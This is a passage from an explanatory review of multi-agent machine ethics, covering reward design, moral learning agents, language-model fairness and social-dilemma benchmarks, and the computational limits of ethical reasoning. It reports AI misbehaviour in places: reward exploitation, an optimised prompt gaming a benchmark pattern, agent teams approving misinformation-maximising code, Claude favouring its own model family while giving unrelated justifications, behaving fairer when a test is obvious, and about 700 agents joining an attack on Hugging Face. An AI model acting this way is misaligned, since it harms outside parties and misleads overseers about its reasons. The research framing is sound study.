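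### Several judges instead of one formula

A formula like this is hard for a resident or regulator to check, and a program may learn to exploit it. For example, a program rewarded for approaching a goal might circle it for ever. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the last chapter of a thesis on the same neighbourhood, describes replacing the formula with several judging programs. These programs assess each act against explicit moral values, and the learner's reward combines their verdicts.

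The thesis tests two kinds of judge. LAJIMA judges use logical rules, in a simplified version of the model in which Robin Hood judged Little John. AJAR judges use arguments that attack each other, as the Jiminy adviser does. If a learner finds a way to cheat an AJAR judge, a designer can add an argument that attacks the judge's approval of that act. Judges need to assess only the current step, because the learner works out which acts lead to better rewards later.

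The programs still learned under both kinds of judge, but the thesis acknowledges that the results could have been better, especially with LAJIMA. A LAJIMA judge gives exactly six verdicts, one for each quantity the program sets. An AJAR judge can use any number of arguments, so its rewards could reflect more finely how close an act came to being right. However, someone must choose how to turn a set of arguments into a number, so AJAR still relies partly on a formula.

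The judges do not solve the problem of many programs learning at once. To protect privacy, a program receives no data about its neighbours' observations, actions or rewards, and the thesis describes their behaviour as a kind of noise. Difference rewards reduce the effect of that noise on learning, but they do not help a program predict what its neighbours will do next.

### Learning a character

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022), Stenseke tried to train lasting traits in simulated agents. In the simulation, 100 agents live on an island without food. Every day each agent crosses a bridge to one of four other islands, with a 10% chance of falling into the water on the way. Only one of the four islands has food. Agents can ask each other where the food is, call for rescue and beg. Each agent's courage, generosity and honesty are numbers between −1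 and 1 that determine how it responds.

The rescue rule shows why more altruism is not always better. Each time someone falls in, the simulation draws a current strength between −1 and 1, and a passing agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the current. The chance of success falls steadily from 100% at −1 to zero at 1, and a failed attempt drowns both agents. One agent dies if the passing agent does nothing, while an attempt leads to either no deaths or two. An attempt therefore saves lives on average only when it is more likely than not to succeed, which happens when the current is below 0. This makes 0 the best level of courage, halfway between cowardice and recklessness, which fits Aristotle's view of a virtue as a mean between two extremes.

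After each response, the agent strengthens or weakens the trait that produced it, depending on the reward the agent received. Selfish agents reward themselves for refusing to help. Praise-and-blame agents reward themselves for responses that others praise. A third type combines selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents also copied the traits of agents of the same type that had received more reward. The table gives the death rate after 1,000 days, averaged over ten runs.

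| Type of reward | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| No learning | 2.45 | – |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Praise and blame did only a little better than no learning, and the gap was smaller than the usual variation between runs without learning. Stenseke says the gain was small because praise encouraged reckless rescues and excessive giving. Copying raised the death rate among selfish agents by a third because it spread the traits that earned the most reward, which were harmful.

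Stenseke points out that selfish agents in a mixed population could live off the selfless ones. The experiment avoids this problem because every population contained only one type of agent.

### Mixed populations and language models

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied populations that include utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based learners as well as selfish ones. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and choose their partners. Each agent learns from an intrinsic reward, a score that reflects its own moral outlook and may differ from its payoff in the game.

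The delivery street, without the resident, shows how such outlooks might differ. A utilitarian robot whose reward is the two robots' combined payoff gets 8 if both go slow, 7 if one goes fast and 4 if both do, so it does better by going slow whatever its partner does. A deontological robot might receive a penalty for going fast if its partner went slow the day before. That penalty gives it no reason to go slow with a partner that went fast. A robot rewarded for equality would get the same reward from payoffs of 4 each as from 2 each. If its partner always goes fast, it does best by going fast too.

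Letting agents choose their partners changes the incentives, because a selfish agent may lose future games if others learn to avoid it. Tennant and colleagues found that some types of moral agent could steer selfish agents towards more cooperation. The effect of an ethical reward therefore depends on which other agents are learning, so testing an agent only against copies of itself could be misleading.

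The same team later used intrinsic rewards to fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*). In some runs, its opponent followed a fixed rule of copying the model's previous move. In others, the opponent was a second language model learning at the same time. The training could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple two-player games.

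*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead trains GPT-4o to imitate moves calculated in advance. These are the best moves for a selfish player and for a moral one, who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The calculation assumes fixed beliefs about how the other player behaves, which may become outdated if that player is learning.

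Training can also teach a model to reason using one ethical theory. In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's score for agreement with utilitarianism on unfamiliar dilemmas from about 0.21 to 0.96. Deontological training raised the score for agreement with deontology from about 0.21 to 0.66, and virtue ethics remained difficult. The model answered written dilemmas, so no other learner could respond to its choices.

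### When does a weight guarantee ethical behaviour?

The two thresholds on the delivery street, 1/7 and 2/5, are each A's gain from going fast divided by the others' loss. If B is slow, A gains 2 and the others lose 5, so the gain and loss balance when A gives the others' loss a weight of 2/5. If B is fast, A gains 1 and the others lose 7, which gives 1/7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed a more general method from the same kind of comparison. They treat the agent's own goal and its ethical score as separate objectives, then look for a weight at which it is safe to add them.

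For a single learner, the guarantee depends on these conditions:

- The problem has a finite number of states and acts.
- The probabilities of what follows each act do not change.
- At least one policy is fully ethical, meaning that it breaks no requirement and earns the highest possible score for praiseworthy acts.
- The learner finds a policy that maximises the combined reward.

Above a certain weight, then, the learner's policy is always fully ethical, and it is the best of the fully ethical policies for the agent's own goal. The proof relies on there being only finitely many policies, which means that those that are not fully ethical have a smallest ethical shortfall and a largest gain for the agent. If the weight is greater than the largest gain divided by the smallest shortfall, no gain can make up for the shortfall that comes with it.

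Vishwanath and colleagues describe the team's usual test, a "public civility game" in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent has to learn to take the rubbish to a bin instead of throwing it at another agent.

The guarantee does not carry over automatically to a group of learners, because their learning changes the probabilities. It still holds on the delivery street because a weight above 2/5 is high enough whatever B does. In general, it would require a weight high enough for every way the other agents might behave, and a fully ethical policy available in each case. The guarantee also takes the ethical score as given, so if the score leaves out resident C, a higher weight will not make the agents take C into account.

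### Is a reward the right place for ethics?

Ghasemi and Crowley argued in December 2025 that much of this research has the wrong aim. They say that fixed rules fail in ambiguous or changing situations, and that rewards usually combine several moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit the score. They propose training stable dispositions and testing whether these last when an agent's partners or incentives change.

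The delivery street example shows why the worry about incentives is reasonable. With a weight of 1/2, A goes slow. Suppose its payoff for being the only fast robot rises from 6 to 7. If B is slow, A's reward for going fast is now 9, against 8.5 for going slow, so A speeds up. Two slow robots would still produce the higher total, 13 against 11, so a small change in A's incentives has changed its behaviour without changing the best joint action.

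An agent's behaviour can also depend on its partner. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) scored how morally several language models behaved against different opponents. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored relatively high and were consistent in a game about contributing to a shared fund, but their behaviour varied more in the prisoner's dilemma.

Ghasemi and Crowley suggest, among other methods, penalising a program for moving away from a template of virtuous behaviour. An earlier experiment with this method used one agent in a simple role-playing game, so the method is untested with other learners. Their paper proposes research and reports no experiments of its own. They leave open whether any of their methods can avoid turning ethics back into a single reward.

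Stenseke's agents did learn dispositions, but the reward determined which ones, and selfish rewards produced harmful traits. A stable habit also isn't always good, since a robot that goes slow out of habit would do so even when delivering urgent medicine.

This disagreement is hard to settle with the present evidence because all the multi-agent results come from small simulated worlds or simple games. The maximin result comes from four agents on a grid, and the result about courage and generosity comes from 100 agents with three traits each. Tennant and colleagues trained a real language model, but on games with two players and two moves. The neighbourhood is the most realistic setting, since its buildings' needs come from American data on energy use, but its designers wrote all the moral rules themselves and did no field tests.

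Keeping several rewards separate, as Ghasemi and Crowley recommend, makes the trade-offs visible, but a program still has to choose one act. In the thesis on the neighbourhood, the user sets a minimum acceptable level for each moral value, and the program looks for an act that meets them all. If there is none, it asks the user to choose among the best alternatives and repeats that choice in similar situations. This gives each household control over its own program, but gives no say to the neighbours whose comfort depends on the choice.

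## How do large language models weigh the interests of many parties?

Someone can describe the parties to a large language model in words and ask it to divide something among them, without writing a new reward formula for each problem. Researchers have mostly tested models in this role as released, without training them in negotiation or fine-tuning them with moral rewards. The findings depend on whether a study asks a model to judge a dilemma, has it act in one, or has a group of models act together. For example, a model can write sensibly about a shared resource and then help to use it up.

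### A model as mayor

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) told each of 20 models that it was the mayor of a small town. The mayor assigned tasks one at a time to 12 members, which were weaker language models. Only the member who got a task earned a commission for it, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers asked the mayor to allocate the work "fairly and efficiently".

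The benchmark has 63 sequences of 50 tasks, which are research questions and mathematics problems. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same members tend to do well throughout a sequence. If a member fails, the mayor can assign the task again. After each attempt, the mayor sees every member's record, the overall return and the inequality of the task counts. The score is:

score = (1 − Gini coefficient of task counts) × (reward for correct answers / cost)

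The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if every member gets the same number of tasks to nearly 1 if one member gets them all. Dividing an answer's length by the speed of the model that wrote it gives a rough measure of computing time. The table compares the best and worst models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
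| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Member with fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Members with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models, and the other two rules beat all of them. GPT-5-High's equality score of 0.415 is about what would result if five members split all the tasks evenly and the other seven got none.

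GPT-5-High came last even though it ranked second on a general conversation leaderboard. Shi and colleagues think such models rely too much on first impressions. Before the first task, the mayor sees each member's results on general tests. The correlation between these results and the number of tasks a member received was 0.80 for GPT-5-High and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. For Grok 4, it was 0.88, while the correlation with members' actual returns was only 0.26. Some of the inequality may therefore come from poor predictions about who would do well rather than a willingness to sacrifice equality.

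### Does a task count measure welfare?

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong "utilitarian" preference because they favour productive members even though this reduces equality. Their conclusion assumes that task counts measure welfare and that favouring output is utilitarian.

In the story, every task pays a commission, so counting tasks amounts to counting income. But the measure treats each task as pure gain even though it also takes work, and some workers may need the income more than others. The benchmark has no information about the burden of the work or the workers' needs.

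The word "utilitarian" is harder to defend. If welfare means commissions, the total that a utilitarian maximises is 60 whether one member gets all 60 or 12 members get five each. If welfare grows with the square root of income, the total is 26.8 for the equal division and 7.7 for the unequal one, so a utilitarian would share out the work. A utilitarian could still care about output because the finished project might benefit the town, but the benchmark does not measure that benefit. The score is not a Nash product either, since it multiplies equality by return on cost.

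The models did not favour output very effectively either. Hunyuan-TurboS had the highest efficiency score, 69.46, which was little more than half the best-returns rule's score. The highest equality score was Kimi-K2's 0.637, well below that of random assignment. A mayor that deliberately gave up equality for output should have got more output.

### Short answers and social pressure

In a further test, the researchers limited the mayor's explanations to one short sentence. Task counts became less equal for eight of the nine models with detailed results. For DeepSeek-V3, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that models become more utilitarian when they reason less. However, efficiency rose for five of the nine models and fell for four, so the loss of equality did not reliably bring more output.

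They also put pressure on ten of the models. In one prompt, an unfair mayor faced dismissal, and in another, fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. On average, each prompt raised equality by 0.08 and lowered efficiency by six or seven points. Appeals to justice or to the team's shared values raised equality by only 0.02 or 0.03.

Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise both began with the order "You must be fair", which the gentler appeals did not contain, so the models may have just been obeying that order. Even with the threat or the promise, no model scored as high as the rule of choosing the member with the fewest tasks.

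### The same model can give different verdicts

Later audits have found that models' judgements about fairness depend on how the problem is presented. One such audit, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), compared models with people on matched problems about dividing goods that cannot be split. The models preferred stricter standards of fairness than people did but behaved more selfishly. Fine-tuning on existing data did little to bring their answers closer to human judgements.

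In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models written requests for financial help. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, which made the purpose of the test obvious, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. When Lukk disguised the test, bias by race and gender was several times greater, though still small overall. Models favoured minorities when they rated claimants one at a time but penalised some groups when they ranked claimants side by side.

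If a model splits things equally between people when it is obviously being tested, that is weak evidence of how it will treat the same people in ordinary use. A charity that switched from rating applicants to ranking them might unintentionally change who benefits.

### Understanding the payoffs and acting on them

Unlike a mayor, who has no stake in the division, a model that is one of the parties may have to give something up to help another. Economists speak of moral hazard when people bear the full burden of an effort that others cannot easily observe, but get only part of the benefit. Malenfant (2026) turned this problem into a game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

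Two agents each have to choose from several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. To check, that agent must pay a fee and give up a reward from its own work. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds only if both agents finally choose their best safe option.

In one experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if, and only if, the tested model checked. Success was worth 1.00 in total, and the model got a stated share of it. Checking cost the model 0.35 in lost reward plus the fee, so it was in the model's own interest only when:

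model's share > 0.35 + fee

If the fee is 0.10 and the model's share is 40%, checking earns the model 0.40 and costs it 0.45. The model therefore loses 0.05, while its partner gains 0.60. The table shows how often three models checked when they stood to lose 0.05, break even or gain 0.05.

| Model | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
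| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, checked more than half the time at every share and fee. All five models understood the payoffs, since they identified the more profitable choice at least 99.7% of the time in a separate test. Yet Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking would cost it more than it gained, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. In some of their written explanations, these two models accepted the loss to keep the partner from an unsafe choice.

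Opus 4.8 is puzzling because it checked less often when it stood to lose 0.05 than across all the losing cases. If it had been weighing its own loss against its partner's gain, it should have helped most often when the loss was small.

Generosity also did not carry over to the full game, in which the model played both agents. Both agents did better if both checked, as long as the fee was below 0.30. Above 0.15, however, either agent could gain by not checking, so the game became a social dilemma. GPT-5.6 Sol still checked 70% of the time at a fee of 0.30. Fable 5, which had been generous with a scripted partner, checked only 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any fee.

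A good team result doesn't prove that a model is helpful either. When Malenfant used an automatic method to improve Muse Spark's prompt, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The option that looked best in these games was always the unsafe one, and the new prompt relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the option that looked worst was the unsafe one.

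### Sharing a resource

Larger groups face similar choices when they share a resource. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Starting from a full lake, the five can each take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

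Of the 13 models in the main results, eight never kept a resource going for the full year. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3%, but this fell to 33.3% when a selfish newcomer joined an established group. Talking reduced overuse by 21%.

Survival also improved when agents considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did, much as in Roemer's Kantian equilibrium. But the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), included the largest catch that the group could sustain. The models therefore had less arithmetic to do, which may explain the improvement as much as moral reasoning does.

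Newer models have not solved this kind of problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in teams of five copies of the same model. In one game, the agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. In the other, apples grow back faster if more apples remain nearby, so eating too many ruins the orchard. The agents cannot talk to each other. They must discover some of the rules over five trials, and they keep notes between trials.

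Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games, but every team eventually exhausted the orchard. Guo and colleagues report that even the strongest model reasoned explicitly about the dilemma in its notes but still depleted the resource or let others exploit it. In the river game, learning the rules often raised the team's rewards but left fewer agents doing the cleaning, an uneven burden that the team's average reward would not show.

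In a team of five different models, one cooperative agent gave up some of its own reward to keep the river clean, but it could not save the orchard. The difference makes sense because one agent can clean the river for everyone, while the others can still take any apples it leaves on the tree.

These results do not show that the 2026 models are worse than GPT-4o, because the agents in GovSim could negotiate and knew how the fish grew back. Guo and colleagues also tested each team on only three versions of each game. But the models' notes show that recognising a social dilemma is not enough to resolve it.

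### Changing the rules of the game

Another approach is to make cooperation more rewarding. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared fund, and told them to maximise their own points. The newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost always made the selfish choice. Only GPT-4o often cooperated.

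The researchers then added different ways to support cooperation. In the table, 0 is the players' average payoff if everyone is selfish, and 1 is the average if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Added rule | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition: the same players meet again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
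| Reputation: players see a new partner's recent choices | 0.32 | – |
| Fuller reputation: they also see the records of that partner's past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation: players may let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on their choices | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, fuller reputation information, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation among rational players, provided repeated games are likely enough to continue. In practice, the effects of these mechanisms differed greatly. Giving players more information about reputations made the results worse, perhaps because the models handled long histories badly.

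Selection increased selfishness in the original games but favoured cooperation once the rules changed. The models mostly cited self-interest to explain their choices, whether or not they cooperated. The selfish choices are weak evidence of the models' values, because the models were instructed to be selfish.

Contracts worked well for the players, but every party in these games is a player, so the results don't show how contracts would affect someone who isn't, like resident C on the delivery street.

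### When a team overlooks someone

The models in these games have separate goals, but businesses also use teams of models that share a goal. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that nobody can reliably infer how a population of agents will behave from its members alone, and evidence from small teams supports this.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1, on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a client asks a consultancy for a plan, such as one to increase a regional bank's profits. The researchers based each of these ten on a real case in which a US federal agency accused a company of breaking the law.

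In the other two tasks, the agents write software. One program recommends news articles, and false stories attract more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the software, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. For the consultancy plans, another model graded each plan from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. They also refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who didn't know which plans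 came from teams also rated the teams' plans less ethical, at an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. A single agent saw the whole problem, including the people a plan might harm. In a team, a manager divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections often ignored ethical concerns that were not in their instructions. When some agents did raise concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and the agent reviewing it approved it despite having written a more balanced one itself.

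The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consultancy task and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it did not shrink on the news task. Teams of GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, but this is not reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

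Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and their ethics scores for the consultancy plans measure how well Claude follows Anthropic's principles. The sepsis result is easier to interpret because a missed case clearly harms a patient, whatever principles one holds. A missed case also creates a problem of many hands, where responsibility is hard to assign, because each agent may have done its job as instructed.

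### How models treat each other

Models that work together could also count one another as affected parties. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for another agent's own sake, how one's acts might benefit or harm it. They measured behaviour that looks like such regard, but a model may help another for a different reason, such as a general habit of being helpful. It is also uncertain whether language models have any welfare.

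The researchers placed five models in seven settings. In one, the model manages another model that has received abusive comments on its code, and the researchers record whether the manager comforts it or reports the reviewer. In another, the model needs all of a shared computer's capacity, but a second model cannot work unless the first gives some up. In a third, another model posts that it is struggling with a proof. In a fourth, a user asks the model to design an experiment that might harm another model, if models can be harmed.

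Averaged across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard in 38% of cases and the other four models in 27% to 32%. Rates varied widely between settings. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up computing time but almost never comforted another model. In 43% of cases, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a model they managed, but they supported a struggling peer in only 14%.

Whether Opus 4.8 helped also depended on how great the need was and how much other work it would have to neglect. In one test, it was far more likely to abandon its own task when a peer expressed great distress. In another, it monitored conversations between agents and could step in when one agent abused another, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. This pattern appeared in three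 of the six conversations tested. Cassel and colleagues consider it reasonable from a utilitarian point of view, because the monitor's time might do more good elsewhere.

Other influences are harder to justify. Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own families, while Grok showed less. To test whether the name alone mattered, the researchers switched the labels in a setting where Claude could share resources. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51% of sessions when it was labeled "Opus 4.8", but with the real Opus 4.8 in only 15% when it was labeled "GPT-5.5".

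Claude did not usually mention the label in its explanations, so anyone who relied on them would miss the favouritism. When it believed the other model was Claude, it described sharing as "maximizing efficiency" in 76% of sessions. When it believed the other was a different model, it justified keeping the resources in 87% of sessions by saying it needed to focus on its own task.

This could harm people as well as models. If a lender's agent gives worse terms to agents from other model families, the customers who use those agents get worse loans, even if no model has any welfare.

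If models cared more about one another, that would not always be better for everyone else. Cassel and colleagues discuss a test during which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR found that agents joined partly from "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some risked their own scores to test techniques for the others. Nobody knows whether they acted out of regard for one another or treated the whole group as a single self. In either case, they cooperated well and harmed an outside party.

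## What limits how many agents one model can cover?

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each could only join or stay out, the group had 2^700 possible joint actions, a 211-digit number that is too large for any computer to list them all.

Each extra decision-maker multiplies the number of joint actions. Dividing blame among the decision-makers also takes more computation, because an exact Shapley value requires the blame of every group, or coalition, they could form.

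| Decision-makers | Joint actions with four acts each | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | about 1.2 billion billion | about 1.1 billion |

A robot that can simulate about 30 acts every half second would need almost five hours to try every joint action of ten agents.

People who are affected but make no decisions require much less computation than decision-makers. Stenseke (2023) calculates in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that comparing two acts by five preferences of each of 8 billion people takes 80 billion steps, or 80 seconds on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. Doubling the population would double the number of steps, whereas adding one decision-maker with four possible acts would quadruple it.

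### Why equilibria are hard to find

To predict what agents will do, a model usually searches for a Nash equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one, if players may choose at random. Finding an equilibrium can be much harder than checking a proposed one, which is easy because a program only has to test whether any player would gain by switching.

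Finding an equilibrium is like walking through a building in which each room has at most one door in and one door out, starting from an entrance that has only a door out. Someone who keeps walking forward can never return to an earlier room, so the walk must end in a room with no door out, which represents an equilibrium. This guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but the walk may pass through an enormous number of rooms, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

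*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) describes this structure in technical terms. Problems that have it belong to a class called PPAD. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) gives other examples, such as finding market prices that balance supply and demand, and dividing a cake so that nobody envies anyone else's share. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proves that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class, even with two players. A two-player game is large when there are many acts to choose from.

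Finding an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a little by switching acts, is still hard. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes Aviad Rubinstein's result that, under plausible assumptions, the time needed to find one with a small, fixed tolerance grows faster than any fixed power of the number of acts.

An ethical model often needs the best equilibrium, not just any equilibrium. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. But these results concern the worst cases. The delivery street example needed only a few lines of arithmetic, and many larger games have a structure that makes them easy to solve.

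### Ethical theories as computing problems

Stenseke also asks how much computation different ethical theories require. To isolate the problem of choosing a plan, he imagines an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan's outcome. An agent that can combine four acts has 15 possible plans, or 64 if the order of the acts matters. If ten agents have 64 plans each, a computer that consulted the oracle a billion times a second would need more than 36 years to compare all their joint plans. Without the oracle, the agent must also predict the outcomes, which is hard in general.

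Following rules can be much faster than weighing consequences. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which the time needed to check a plan against duties grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, while the utilitarian check belonged to a far harder class of problems. But applying a rule such as "do not harm others" still requires predicting harm, and a simple rule works well only if somebody has already learned when it applies. Virtue ethics, which Stenseke treats as a learning problem, requires suitable examples and a prior decision about what counts as doing well.

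Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This rules out a program that quickly finds the best answer to every moral problem of any size, but not one that handles five cars at a crossing well. He also proposes that a moral theory should ask only for calculations its followers can carry out. Many utilitarians would object that their theory is a standard for judging acts and doesn't also have to be a method for choosing them.

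Modeling agents' beliefs about other agents' beliefs takes still more computation. Suppose agent A considers four models of agent B, each of which contains four models of A, and so on for four levels. A then has 4^4 = 256 decision problems to solve, each of them hard. Modeling fewer levels may work almost as well. Stenseke cites studies of negotiation and rock-paper-scissors in which reasoning beyond the second level brought no notable advantage, and an analysis of many games which found that people average about 1.5 levels.

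### Making the model smaller

If each agent affects only a few others, a model can leave out most combinations of acts. Suppose ten robots work along a road, each with four possible acts and a payoff that depends only on its own act and those of two neighbours. Each robot needs a table of 4³ = 64 payoffs, so the model needs 640 numbers instead of more than ten million. Game theorists call this a graphical game. It is much easier to write down but can still be hard to solve. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) notes that finding exact equilibria on an arbitrary network is still PPAD-complete.

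The simplification can also leave out harm that adds up from many small effects. If each of 1,000 robots makes noise that lowers the welfare of every resident of a city by 0.01 units, a designer might reasonably drop each link as negligible, even though together the robots lower each resident's welfare by 10 units.

Sampling requires no assumptions about who affects whom. A program can draw random orders in which the group might form and average what each agent adds when it joins, instead of evaluating every coalition. For 100 agents, 10,000 random orders require about a million evaluations, while an exact calculation requires 2^100. If the agents are alike and one of them tips the outcome in each order, each agent's true share is 0.01, and the estimate is typically off by about 0.001.

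Sampling tends to miss rare disasters. If one joint action in a million is catastrophic, 10,000 random draws have a 99% chance of missing it. Stenseke describes a similar limit on estimating probabilities in causal networks, where a fast method with guaranteed accuracy exists only if no probability is too close to zero.

A model can also cover more agents by describing the crowd as a whole. If ten interchangeable agents each have four possible acts, only the number choosing each act matters, which reduces 1,048,576 joint actions to 286 combinations of numbers. For very large crowds, modellers often replace everyone else with their average behaviour. This works when effects change smoothly with the average, but it can fail near a threshold. Suppose that each of the 100 fishermen independently overfishes with probability 0.08, and that the fish die if at least 10 do so. An average of 8 overfish,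 so a model that uses only the average predicts that the fish will survive, but the probability that they die is about 28%.

### Finding out what people value

Even a model with unlimited computing power needs to know how good each outcome is for each party. Collecting this information can be slow when everyone is honest. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studied how many messages N agents need before their estimates of M objectives probably agree to within a small margin. He proved that, up to a constant factor, this number is enough:

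messages = M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

Here D is the number of possible states in the largest task, ε is the margin and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128. D is often the bigger problem, since a task with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion states. If two agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each state is, the number of messages does not depend on D, but people and machines can rarely assume they share those beliefs. Noisy messages and limited computing power make the guarantees exponentially worse, even though the agents want to cooperate.

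Some parties will not report their welfare honestly. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Caro have welfare of 10, 9 and 1 in outcome X; 8, 6 and 3 in Y; and 4 each in Z. To stop Caro from exaggerating, a designer rescales everyone's reports to run from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Caro, honest | Honest total | Caro, lying | Total with the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
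| Y | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 1 | 2.07 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By claiming that Y is as good as Z, Caro changes the winner from X to Y and gets 3 instead of 1.

A better formula cannot solve this problem in general. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, then either one person is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or someone can sometimes get a better result by reporting a false ranking. Gibbard's version also covers other kinds of report, such as numerical scores.

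The theorem does not show that lying is common or easy, since a liar usually has to guess what others will report. When preferences are limited, some rules also give nobody a reason to lie. For example, suppose the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite. If the rule picks the median favourite, nobody can gain by lying. Ana, Ben and Caro fit this pattern, and the rule picks X. Caro would gain nothing by lying, but cannot report how bad X is.

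### What payments can repair

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, one of the voting methods in the simulation of countries and pollution, can restore the incentive to be honest. Suppose each unit of welfare in the original numbers is worth £1. The method picks the outcome with the highest reported total and charges each person the amount by which their report lowers the total for the others. If everyone is honest, it picks X and nobody pays. If Caro lies to get Y, Ana and Ben's total falls from 19 to 14. Caro then pays £5 for a £2 gain, ending up £3 worse off than if Caro had been honest.

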